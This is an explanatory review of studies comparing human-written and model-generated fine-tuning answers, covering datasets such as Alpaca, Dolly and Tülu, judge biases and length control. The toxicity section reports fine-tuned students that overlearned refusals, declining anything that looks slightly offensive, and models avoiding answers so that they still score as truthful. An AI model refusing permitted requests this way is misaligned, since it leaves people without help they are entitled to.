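# Empirical comparisons of human-written and synthetic demonstration data

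## The three kinds of training answer and how they are compared

A demonstration is a prompt paired with an answer that a language model learns to reproduce. Developers use demonstrations to turn a pretrained model, which only continues text, into an assistant that responds to requests. The answers can come from people, another language model, or both, with one drafting and the other correcting. Researchers have compared these sources since 2022. The comparisons are hard to interpret because changing who writes the answers usually changes several other things about the training data.

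### What training on a demonstration does

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a base model given a question about the capital of France may continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, whereas a tuned model replies that the capital is Paris. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which many researchers call instruction tuning, turns a base model into a tuned one by training it further on demonstrations, which raises the probability it assigns to each demonstrated answer.

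Training works by reducing a number called the loss. For a demonstration whose answer consists of the tokens $Y$, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, use a loss that amounts to

$$L = -\sum_{t_j \in Y} \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

where $p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$ is the probability that the model, with its current parameters $\theta$, gives to token $t_j$ after all the tokens before it. The sum leaves out the prompt, a practice known as prompt masking. The model still reads the prompt, and its predictions depend on it, but it gets no training signal for predicting the prompt itself. Without the mask, a demonstration with a 900-token prompt and a 100-token answer would devote nine tenths of its loss terms to the user's request. Because of the mask, the answers "are what the model actually learns from", as Lambert puts it, and so it matters who writes them.

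Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, follows directly from the loss. For an answer of $n$ tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(\frac{L}{n}\right)$$

If a model gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, so the loss is ln 64, or about 4.16, and the perplexity is exactly 4. This means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. If training raises the probabilities to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, the loss falls to 1.83 and the perplexity to 1.84.

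A low perplexity means only that the text is close to what the model would predict, and the answer may still be wrong or unhelpful. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT, OpenAI's early assistant built on GPT-3, with 16 passes through their demonstrations. The model began to overfit after the first pass, as its loss, and so its perplexity, rose on demonstrations kept out of training. But people's ratings of its answers kept improving with further passes.

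### Kinds of answer

A human-written answer is one that a person composes without a model's draft. The term covers very different writers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors using a screening test, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. LIMA, a 2023 set of about a thousand demonstrations, took most of its material from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, according to NLP News' *An Overview of Instruction Tuning Data*. People wrote those texts too, but without an AI assistant in mind.

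A model-generated answer, or synthetic answer, is written by a language model. The model that writes it is the generator, and the model that trains on it is the student. The generator is often the stronger model, and practitioners call this distillation. A model can also be its own generator and train on its own filtered output.

The third kind of answer is mixed. In a human-edited answer, a person corrects or rewrites a model's draft. In a model-revised answer, a model rewrites a draft, for example to bring it into line with a written principle about harmful requests. Mixed answers are hard to place on a scale between the other two kinds, since an editor may replace nearly everything or fix one wrong date and leave the draft's length and layout unchanged.

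### From hired writers to generated answers

InstructGPT set the early pattern in March 2022. Contractors wrote demonstrations, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 of them before any training on human preferences. In *Self-Instruct* (December 2022), Wang, Kordi and colleagues replaced nearly all of that writing with GPT-3's own output. They wrote 175 example tasks by hand and showed the model eight tasks at a time, six human-written and two from its earlier output, to produce new ones. The model then wrote inputs and answers, and the researchers filtered out near-duplicates and malformed results, leaving 52,445 instructions and 82,439 demonstrations. One researcher checked 200 of the demonstrations and judged only 58% of the answers correct and acceptable. Training GPT-3 on this set still raised its score for word overlap with reference answers from 6.8 to 39.9 on 119 unfamiliar tasks.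 An InstructGPT model trained with human annotations scored 40.8. Untuned GPT-3 had mostly produced irrelevant or repetitive text and failed to stop, so part of the gain probably came from learning to give an answer at all.

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) followed in March. It used the same 175 seed tasks but a stronger generator, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and a much smaller student, Meta's LLaMA 7B. The 52,000 demonstrations cost less than $500, or just under one cent each. The generator was a later member of the InstructGPT family, whose training began with paid writers, so Alpaca may have learned indirectly from some of their work.

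Lambert recalls that human datasets of as few as 10,000 examples gave the best results soon after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and that large synthetic datasets now work best on most tasks. Lambert's explanation is that strong models write better answers than most people can supply at scale, with some exceptions among the hardest reasoning problems. This is a practitioner's summary. Cost and volume changed along with the shift to synthetic data, so separating their effects from that of authorship takes a controlled experiment.

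### The author of the prompt and the author of the answer

InstructGPT and Alpaca differ in who wrote the prompts as well as who wrote the answers. Contractors wrote 11,295 of InstructGPT's 12,725 training prompts and OpenAI customers wrote the other 1,430, while a model wrote nearly all of Alpaca's. Every demonstration has an author for the prompt and an author for the answer, and the label "synthetic" often describes only the author of the answer. ShareGPT, a widely used collection of conversations that chatbot users posted online, has human prompts and model answers. In Baize, ChatGPT wrote both the user's and the assistant's turns, starting from questions that people had posted on Quora and Stack Overflow.

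The table lists seven public datasets. The answer lengths come from the counts in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, rescaled so that the average length is 1 for Dolly, a dataset written by employees of the software company Databricks.

| Dataset | Author of the prompts | Author of the answers | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Databricks employees | Databricks employees | 1.0 |
| Open Assistant | crowd contributors | crowd contributors | 2.3 |
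| ShareGPT | users of chatbots | various models | 3.9 |
| Baize | ChatGPT, from human questions | ChatGPT | 0.6 |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3, from human seed tasks | GPT-3 | 0.3 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003, from human seed tasks | text-davinci-003 | 0.7 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | text-davinci-003, from human seed tasks | GPT-4 | 1.8 |

Human answers are sometimes longer than model answers. The human-written answers in Open Assistant are about three times as long, on average, as the model-written answers in Alpaca. GPT4-Alpaca keeps Alpaca's prompts but uses GPT-4 to generate the answers, and this change alone made the average answer two and a half times as long.

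The prompts determine which topics and tasks the student model trains on, even though the loss excludes them. A study that compares Dolly with Alpaca therefore compares two sets of prompts as well as two sets of answers. Lambert notes that writing prompts has become one of the main uses of paid human work in this kind of training.

### One question answered twice

Fixing the prompt removes that problem and leaves others, as an invented case shows. Suppose the prompt is "How long should I boil an egg?" A hired writer answers: "Seven minutes for a soft yolk, eleven for a hard one. Then run it under the cold tap." A model answers:

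> Great question! The ideal time depends on how you like your yolk:
>
> - **Soft-boiled:** 6–7 minutes
> - **Medium:** 8–9 minutes
> - **Hard-boiled:** 10–12 minutes
>
> **Tips for perfect eggs**
>
> 1. Use eggs that are at least a week old, as they peel more easily.
> 2. Add a tablespoon of salt, which makes the water hotter so that the eggs cook faster.
> 3. Move the eggs to an ice bath for five minutes to stop the cooking.
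>
> Let me know if you'd like recipe ideas!

The second answer is about four times as long as the first. It has headings and lists where the first has two plain sentences, and it adds detail: a medium yolk, the age of the eggs, the ice bath. It also makes more factual claims, one of which is useless in practice because a tablespoon of salt raises the boiling point of a pan of water by only a fraction of a degree. Its tone is different too, with a compliment at the start and an offer at the end.

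The loss does not distinguish the cooking times from the compliment, so a student trained on many such answers becomes more likely to produce the lists, the friendly opening and the doubtful tip along with the useful part. Because the loss is a sum over tokens, the long answer contributes about four times as many terms as the short one unless the researchers correct for length. Taori and colleagues saw this kind of copying in Alpaca, whose answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's because the model that generated its training data wrote short answers.

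If students trained on the long answers perform better, the reason could be the extra information, the layout or the length. Some of these differences depend little on whether a person or a model wrote the answer. A person with different instructions and more time could have written the list, and a model told to reply in two sentences would have written something close to the first answer. The labels "human" and "synthetic" in an experiment therefore also cover the instructions each side received.

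### Five designs

The simplest design trains copies of one base model on different datasets and tests each copy. It ranks the datasets as wholes, but it cannot show whether a difference in results comes from who or what wrote the answers, because prompts, topics and dataset sizes usually differ too. *How Far Can Camels Go?* uses this design with twelve datasets.

In a same-prompt comparison, researchers keep the prompts fixed and change only the source of the answers, as in the egg example. This isolates the effect of the answers but doesn't separate the effects of their length, format and accuracy.

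An ablation retrains a model without one part of its full training mixture, such as the human-written data, to measure what that part added to the rest. A small effect can mean that the part was of little use, or that other data in the mixture taught the model the same things.

In a generator sweep, researchers have several models answer the same prompts, then train the same student model separately on each set of answers. This can show whether a property is common to synthetic answers in general or specific to one generator, which a comparison between people and a single model cannot show.

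The last design fixes the budget and lets the number of demonstrations vary. It shows what a given sum buys, which is often the practical question, and it deliberately combines the effects of quality and quantity. The money spent on Alpaca's 52,000 demonstrations would buy fifty from a writer charging ten dollars each.

### Judges and win rates

Researchers can use a benchmark, a fixed test with known solutions, to score the students on questions with one right answer. Requests for a letter or advice have no single right answer, so a judge reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. The win rate is the share of these comparisons in which the student's answer beats a reference answer, and 50% means that each wins equally often. Win rates against different references are not comparable.

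The judges may be people, who often disagree. The contractors who rated InstructGPT's outputs agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The judge is now more often a language model, which is cheaper and faster but has its own biases, such as favouring longer answers. *How Far Can Camels Go?* used GPT-4 to compare each student's answers to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003, in random order to avoid position bias.

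Results from a small number of comparisons depend a good deal on chance. Five of Alpaca's student authors compared it blind with text-davinci-003, the model that generated its training data, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. Its win rate was 50.3%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

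## Comparisons of whole datasets: the first Tülu study and its contemporaries

In June 2023, Wang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington compared twelve datasets by training a copy of Meta's LLaMA on each. They also trained a model called Tülu on a combination of several of the datasets, and the study is often called by that name. The models are long out of date, but the comparison is still useful because it used the same training setup for human-written and model-generated data and measured several outcomes.

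### What counted as human data

People wrote two of the twelve datasets specifically to train an assistant. For one of them, Dolly, Databricks asked its 5,000 employees for question-and-answer pairs, summaries and creative prose. "We're trying to show the model how to behave," its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, said in Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023). Employees wrote about 15,000 demonstrations of seven kinds, including brainstorming, classification and summaries of Wikipedia text.

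*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers contributed 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings to the Open Assistant project. Volunteers played both the user and the assistant, and NLP News notes that they had detailed guidelines for both roles. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) points out that the guidelines forbade using GPT models.

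Three more datasets, Super-NaturalInstructions (SuperNI), Flan V2 and CoT, are collections of older research tasks. Researchers took existing exercises for language software, such as deciding whether a review is positive, and added written instructions. The answers are often a label or a short phrase, and the average answer in Flan V2 is 31 tokens long. CoT (chain of thought) includes reasoning steps that people wrote out, and its answers average 53 tokens, compared with 358 for ShareGPT.

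Models wrote the answers in the other seven datasets: Self-Instruct, Alpaca, GPT4-Alpaca, Baize, ShareGPT, Code-Alpaca (a set of programming tasks) and Unnatural Instructions (which came from OpenAI's text-davinci-002).

Wang and colleagues built a "human" mixture of 250,000 examples from Flan V2, CoT, Dolly and Open Assistant. Flan V2 and CoT, which are task collections with short answers, supplied 100,000 examples each, so only a fifth of the mixture resembles what a hired writer would produce for a chatbot. The second mixture, Human+GPT, adds ShareGPT, GPT4-Alpaca and Code-Alpaca to the first, for a total of about 491,000 examples. Tülu is LLaMA trained on this larger mixture.

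### Capability results

The study used six measures of capability:

- MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.
- GSM has school mathematics problems.
- BBH has 23 difficult tasks, mostly reasoning.
- TydiQA asks questions in 11 languages and supplies a passage that contains the answer.
- Codex-Eval has 164 Python programming problems, and the score estimates how many a model solves at least once in ten attempts.
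- AlpacaEval is the win rate against text-davinci-003, with GPT-4 as the judge.

The table gives results for selected models with 13 billion parameters (13B).

| Training data | Source of the answers | AlpacaEval | MMLU | GSM | BBH | TydiQA | Codex-Eval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – |
| Flan V2 | task collections | 3.2 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 29.8 |
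| CoT | task collections | 6.0 | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 33.9 |
| Dolly | employees | 13.7 | 45.6 | 18.0 | 28.4 | 46.5 | 31.0 | 30.5 |
| Open Assistant | volunteers | 58.1 | 43.3 | 15.0 | 39.6 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 36.9 |
| Unnatural Instructions | text-davinci-002 | 8.4 | 46.4 | 8.0 | 33.7 | 40.9 | 23.9 | 26.9 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 21.9 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 29.0 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 63.1 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 37.6 |
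| ShareGPT | various models | 70.5 | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 42.0 |
| Human mixture | mostly task collections | 35.0 | 50.2 | 38.5 | 39.6 | 47.0 | 25.0 | 39.2 |
| Human+GPT mixture | both | 56.5 | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 45.2 |

ShareGPT has a higher average score than the human mixture, 42.0 to 39.2, and the combination of the two scores highest at 45.2. But ShareGPT leads the human mixture only because of AlpacaEval, where it scores 70.5 and the human mixture 35.0. On the other five tests, the human mixture averages 40.1 and ShareGPT 36.3, while the combination still scores highest at 42.9.

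Even that lead disappears with LLaMA 65B, the largest version. The human mixture averages 55.6 on the five tests and Human+GPT averages 55.7, while their AlpacaEval scores are 43.4 and 61.8. For a strong base model, then, adding the model-generated data improved open-ended answers and left the average on the other tests almost unchanged.

The human mixture's largest advantage over ShareGPT is on TydiQA, 47.0 against 30.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on data with little multilingual content makes a model forget some of its languages. That can't be the whole explanation, because more than half of Open Assistant is in languages other than English, and training on it also lowered the score, from 43.2 to 33.4. The form of the answers may matter more. TydiQA scores the overlap between the model's words and a short reference answer, so a chatty reply loses points even when it is right,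 and the task collections teach a model to be brief. The mixture's good mathematics score seems to come mainly from CoT, since training on CoT alone gives 40.0 on GSM, compared with 18.0 for Dolly and 15.0 for Open Assistant.

Whether people or models wrote the data does not by itself explain the results. People wrote both Dolly and Open Assistant, yet their AlpacaEval scores are 13.7 and 58.1. Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca, both model-generated, score 21.9 and 63.1. The three datasets with the highest win rates (ShareGPT, GPT4-Alpaca and Open Assistant) have some of the longest answers in the study, which matters because GPT-4's judgments on this test correlate closely with the length and variety of the text. Open Assistant may also have had a small advantage because 188 of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions come from its own evaluation set. But 252 come from Self-Instruct's, and the Self-Instruct model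 won only 5.0% of its comparisons.

Human raters also preferred the combined data, though the human mixture did less badly with them. Eighteen researchers and students judged answers to 332 instructions. *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models* (Wang, 2025) reports that, for the 65B models, the raters preferred Tülu in 50.0% of comparisons and the human-mixture model in 20.1%, and called the rest ties. They judged 79.8% of Tülu's answers acceptable, against 72.3% for the human mixture, so many of the less preferred answers were still adequate. GPT-4 had given the 7B Tülu a higher win rate than the 65B human-mixture model, 48.6% to 43.4%. The raters found fewer of the 7B model's answers acceptable than the 65B human-mixture model's (68.7% to 72.3%), but the difference is only about a dozen instructions.

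### Toxicity and truthfulness

The study also included two tests of undesirable output. ToxiGen's prompts are designed to draw out hateful text about 14 groups of people, and a classifier counts the toxic continuations. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions, and a model scores when its answer is both true and informative. These are the results for the 13B models, with ChatGPT for comparison.

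| Training data | Toxic outputs (%) | True and informative answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 78.9 | 32.9 |
| Open Assistant | 5.2 | 48.6 |
| Alpaca | 58.1 | 39.8 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 1.2 | 56.7 |
| ShareGPT | 2.5 | 60.0 |
| Human mixture | 76.9 | 32.1 |
| Human+GPT mixture | 0.1 | 41.6 |
| ChatGPT | 27.7 | 75.2 |

Several students produced less toxic text than ChatGPT, and less than GPT-4, which scored 10.6%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the students having overlearned refusals. The newer OpenAI models decline some requests, and a student trained on their answers may learn to decline anything that looks slightly offensive, without learning when to help. The study did not test this directly, for example by removing the refusals and retraining.

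Data written by volunteers can apparently teach the same behaviour, since training on Open Assistant reduced toxicity to 5.2% at 13B. But the 7B model trained on the same data produced toxic text 39.2% of the time. Open Assistant makes up only about 14% of the human mixture, which may be why the mixture showed so little of the benefit.

Caution also affects the truthfulness scores, because a model that avoids answering can count as truthful but not as informative. From the 13B to the 30B ShareGPT student, the share of truthful answers rose from 68.5% to 81.4%, but the share of informative answers fell from 91.2% to 71.0%, and the combined score dropped from 60.0% to 52.5%. The 13B human-mixture model, by contrast, gave informative answers to 98.4% of the questions, but only 33.3% of its answers were truthful.

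### Other comparisons from 2022 and 2023

Dettmers and colleagues tested eight datasets a month before the Tülu study and found a similar split. To save memory, they compressed the base model and trained only a small set of added parameters. GPT-4 then scored each fine-tuned model's answers to 80 prompts as a percentage of ChatGPT's score. At 13B, Open Assistant came first with 90.4%, followed by Alpaca with 69.4%, and Flan V2 came last with 47.0%. On MMLU, Flan V2 came first with 51.4, and Open Assistant (46.4) was slightly below the base model before fine-tuning (46.9). The Tülu study counts both Open Assistant and Flan V2, the best and worst datasets for chat here, as human data.

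Honovich, Scialom and colleagues had made a closer comparison in *Unnatural Instructions* (December 2022). They showed text-davinci-002 three examples from SuperNI and had it write and answer a fourth task. Fifteen examples, which took about an hour of human work, were enough to start the process. They trained one copy of Google's 11B T5 model on 64,000 of the generated examples and another on 64,000 from SuperNI, with everything else the same.

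| Test | SuperNI (human) | Unnatural Instructions (model) |
|---|---|---|
| SuperNI's own test tasks | 54.0 | 51.9 |
| T0 held-out tasks | 44.0 | 45.7 |
| BBH, original format | 10.2 | 16.0 |
| BBH, question-answering format | 29.7 | 29.5 |
| LMentry (elementary language skills) | 34.6 | 42.0 |

The model-generated data in Unnatural Instructions did about as well as the human-written data in SuperNI, or better, on everything except SuperNI's own test tasks, even though only 56.5% of 200 checked examples were fully correct. Answers in both datasets are very short, averaging 39 tokens in SuperNI and 24 in Unnatural Instructions. With length and task format roughly matched, switching from human to model data made a modest difference. Models trained on either dataset were poor chatbots, with AlpacaEval win rates below 9% in the Tülu study.

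Two more experiments in the same paper varied the prompts and the answers separately. When Honovich and colleagues had a model reword the instructions but kept the answers, the LMentry score rose from 42.0 to 50.7 and the score on the original BBH format rose from 16.0 to 28.1. Rewording also multiplied the number of examples, but it improved the LMentry score even when the datasets were the same size. In a smaller test with 2,000 examples, the student scored 48.7 when text-davinci-002 wrote everything and 44.2 when untuned GPT-3 wrote the prompts. When GPT-3 also wrote the answers, the score fell to 4.1, mainly because GPT-3 often began with the right answer and then kept writing.

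A generated example cost an estimated two cents, compared with at least fifty cents for a human-written one. For equal spending, models trained on the generated data did better, even on SuperNI's own test tasks.

### LIMA and the effect of selection

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked how few human answers would be enough. Of their 1,000 demonstrations, 400 came from Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow and 150 from creative writing on Reddit. They adapted another 50 from SuperNI and wrote the remaining 200 themselves. They used only Stack Exchange answers that scored at least 10, were between 1,200 and 4,096 characters long and avoided the first person. Their own answers kept a consistent, helpful tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it.

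Zhou and colleagues trained one 65B LLaMA on this set, producing LIMA, and another on Alpaca's 52,000 examples. Crowd workers compared the two models' answers to 300 prompts and preferred LIMA's more often. They also judged LIMA's answer at least as good as text-davinci-003's in 65% of cases, and as GPT-4's in 43%. The test may have favoured LIMA somewhat, because members of the research team wrote 230 of the 300 prompts. Different people wrote the training and test prompts, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge significant contact between the two groups.

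Their smaller experiments with a 7B model show how much selection matters when people write all the answers. A model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers scored about half a point higher, on a six-point scale of helpfulness, than one trained on 2,000 unfiltered answers. Using up to 16 times as much filtered data brought no further improvement. ChatGPT graded the responses in both experiments.

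Zhou and colleagues used these results to argue for their "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which format to use with people. If this is right, a demonstration's author matters mainly as a source of style, and a small, consistent set from any competent author should be enough.

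LIMA compared selected human answers with unselected model answers, so its win over Alpaca does not show that human authorship was the reason. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) matched the size of LIMA's dataset by taking the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca. A Llama-2-7B model trained on these answers beat one trained on LIMA's data in 46.3% of comparisons and lost in 28.3%, with GPT-4 as the judge. The two models wrote answers of similar length, so a bias toward long answers in the judge does not readily explain the result. Selecting model-written answers by length alone was therefore enough to reverse the ranking on Llama-2-7B, although the same answers failed to beat LIMA's data on Llama-2-13B.

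### What later work changed

Later work has weakened the claim that a thousand examples are enough. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that scores on benchmarks with objective answers kept rising with the number of demonstrations, following a power law. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". LIMA's plateau was in helpfulness ratings given by a model, which may level off while mathematics or reasoning is still improving.

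*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) defends a more precise version of the hypothesis. It measures how long a program must be to get a given level of performance out of a model. The pretrained model could already reach strong performance, but post-training made the programs needed to reach it much shorter.

Dataset rankings also depend on the base model. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, trained more than 1,000 models and found that some pairings of training data and test worked well for every base model, while the results of others varied substantially between models. Perplexity consistently predicted how much the training would help, often better than the superficial similarity between the training data and the test. The Tülu results therefore depend partly on the use of LLaMA as the base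 model. The Allen Institute has since replaced the original mixture twice, in Tülu 2 and Tülu 3.

Some newer comparisons label datasets as human even though a model wrote the answers. In *HSS-Synth*, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared 14 datasets on Qwen3-8B-Base, a much stronger base model than LLaMA 13B. They list WildChat as "human-crafted", but users wrote only its prompts and ChatGPT wrote the answers. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same label to WildChat and ShareGPT. In *HSS-Synth*, WildChat came sixth with an average of 51.7, against 50.7 for the base model, but this result is not evidence about human-written answers. Training on half of the datasets lowered the model's average.

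Among the twelve datasets in the Tülu study, no pair has human and model answers to the same prompts. GPT4-Alpaca shares its prompts with Alpaca, but models wrote both sets of answers, and changing the model moved the AlpacaEval score by 41 points. Dolly and Open Assistant are both human-written, and their scores differ by 44 points. The gap between the human mixture and ShareGPT is smaller than either, at 35.5 points. These two also differ in tasks, answer length and number of turns, so the study can't isolate how much of the gap comes from whether a person or a model wrote the answers. That requires a same-prompt comparison such as *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), which keeps Dolly's prompts and compares the answers employees wrote with answers from models.

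## What can distort a comparison between human and model answers

Even when humans and models answer the same prompts, several differences other than authorship can confound the result, and they bias it in different directions. Judge models tend to favour student models trained on model-generated answers. When a chatbot secretly wrote some of the "human" answers, the two kinds of data look more alike than they are.

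### Answer length

In the first Tülu study, GPT-4's win rates for the 13B students had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in their answers, counting each repeated token once. Wang and colleagues then built a dummy judge that always picked the answer with more unique tokens. Its win rates were generally higher than GPT-4's, but they accounted for 91% of the variation in them. Length may also explain why GPT-4 and the human raters ranked the 7B Tülu and the 65B human-mixture model in opposite orders.

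A correlation between length and win rate could arise because better student models write more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tested this by changing only the instruction. They used a later version of AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 Turbo supplies the reference answers and judges the comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when asked to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

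Their remedy, the length-controlled win rate, estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the reference answers. It fits a regression to the judge's decisions, which in simplified notation is

$$P(\text{win}) = \text{logistic}\left(a + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + d_x\right)$$

Here $a$ is the model's general advantage over the reference, and $d_x$ adjusts for the difficulty of instruction $x$. The middle term models the effect of length, where $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference, and $\phi$ is the strength of the effect. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length matters less, and the logistic function turns the total into a probability. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over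 all 805 instructions.

In an invented example with $a + d_x = 0.2$, $\phi = 1$ and an answer one standard deviation longer than the reference, the predicted chance of winning is 72%. Without the length term it is 55%, so most of the apparent lead comes from length.

The correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also brought the ranking of 38 models closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, but the improvement fell just short of conventional statistical significance (p = 0.07).

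Length-controlled win rates are still somewhat sensitive to length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) raised one model's rate from 23% to 29% by changing the requested length. The correction also does not adjust for a judge's preference for lists or its own writing, though Dubois and colleagues note that the regression could include terms for these. It also treats every effect of length as a bias. If hired writers left out a step that the user needed, their answers would be shorter and worse, and the correction may hide a real fault. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving writers and models the same target length when collecting answers, and by reporting the win rate with and without the correction.

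### Judges that favour model text

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared GPT-4's choices with people's on pairs of answers that included one of GPT-4's own. GPT-4's choice matched theirs 94.5% of the time when people preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. This 52-point gap probably overstates the bias, since people preferred GPT-4's answer in most pairs, and the pairs it lost may have been closer and harder to judge.

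Wataoka and colleagues suggest that a model may favour its own writing when judging answers because that writing has low perplexity, meaning it is predictable to the judge. They could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, so they tested the idea on six open models. Most favoured the answer with lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people did. For four of the six, the preference was about the same whether the judge or another model had written the text.

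If this is right, using a judge from another company only partly solves the problem. Assistants trained on similar data probably also assign high probability to one another's text, which would put a student model trained on human answers at a disadvantage whichever of them was the judge.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that clear marking criteria do not remove self-preference. They asked 12 judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether answers met requirements that a program can check, such as containing no commas. Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass a failing answer if they had written it. On a coding benchmark, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own programs as with those of unrelated models, but 97% of its verdicts were correct, so this is a ratio between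 small error rates.

On HealthBench, a test of medical advice with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. Judges showed more bias when choosing between two answers, the method behind win rates, than when checking criteria or giving scores. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

Pombal and colleagues also found that the bias is related to how well a judge recognises its own output, so perplexity may not fully explain it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) examines two other factors, response style and post-training data, as possible ways to reduce self-preference on open-ended tasks.

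For training data, the most worrying case is a judge that also generated one side's demonstrations. Pombal and colleagues cite earlier findings that judges favour models trained on data those judges generated. The first Tülu study had this problem, because GPT-4 generated the answers in GPT4-Alpaca and then judged the student trained on them. But the bias does not change every ranking. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large all ranked the same five models in the same order. Large differences between students are therefore fairly safe, but small ones need a panel of judges from other families and a sample of human ratings.

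### Giving the judge a human-written answer

Another remedy is to show the judge a human-written answer. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *HREF* with 438 instructions across 11 categories and a human-written answer to each instruction. They paired answers from 32 models with answers from Llama 3.1 405B, making 1,752 pairs with a balance of longer and shorter answers. Four people judged each pair without seeing the human-written answer. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the majority of those four people.

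| Judge | Agreement without a human answer (%) | Agreement with a human answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59.4 | 62.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.8 | 66.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.2 | 67.9 |
| Smallest Llama 3.1 | 58.7 | 56.8 |
| A person, for comparison | 67.0 | – |

The gains are modest and depend on the task. For Llama 3.1 70B, agreement on questions about a supplied text rose from 64.8% to 73.0%, but on brainstorming it fell from 65.3% to 62.5%, perhaps because one person's ideas are a poor standard for someone else's. References written by GPT-4 Turbo helped the judges less than human-written ones. Lyu and colleagues therefore chose the best method for each category, which raised agreement to 69.4%. That figure is somewhat inflated because they chose the methods using the same pairs on which they measured agreement.

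The human-written answers also reduced length bias. With them, Llama 3.1 70B chose longer answers only 1.4 percentage points more often than shorter ones. People in this study did not favour longer answers either. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched their choices 43.1% of the time, and always choosing the shorter one 53.2%.

But when Lyu and colleagues asked the judges to compare a model's answer directly with the human-written one, all four strongly preferred the model's. The researchers suspect that the judges were responding to style, but nobody collected human ratings of these pairs, so the model answers may sometimes have been better. Either way, a judge's preference for model answers over human ones is weak evidence unless people share it.

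### Unequal amounts of data and training settings

Large differences in dataset size can make authorship look more important than it is. Wang and colleagues trained each 13B student for two passes through its dataset. ShareGPT has 11 times as many examples as Dolly, and its answers are about four times as long, so the ShareGPT student trained on about 44 times as many answer tokens as the Dolly student, even counting only one answer per conversation.

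A comparison that uses equal numbers of human and model demonstrations can still give them unequal weight. Suppose a training batch contains a human answer of 100 tokens and a model answer of 900. Averaging the loss over all 1,000 tokens gives the model answer 90% of the weight, while averaging within each answer first gives each answer half. While developing Tülu 3, the Allen Institute found that a common software library switched between these calculations depending on how it divided the batch. The developers settled on summing the loss, which gives every token equal weight.

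The chat template and learning rate can also affect the comparison. Changing only the template that marks the turns of a conversation moved the average score of an early version of Tülu 3 between 51.6 and 53.0. The learning rate that suits long model answers may not suit short human ones, so a fair comparison tunes the settings separately for each dataset, with equal effort. Even if both datasets start with the same prompts, filtering can leave them with different ones, so researchers who discard a model's failed answers also need to discard the human answers to those prompts.

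### Chance

Training the same model twice on the same data gives different results, because a random seed controls details such as the order of the examples. The Allen Institute trained the 70B SFT version of Tülu 3 with three seeds, and the average scores were 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. Five runs of the 8B version all scored between 59.8 and 60.1.

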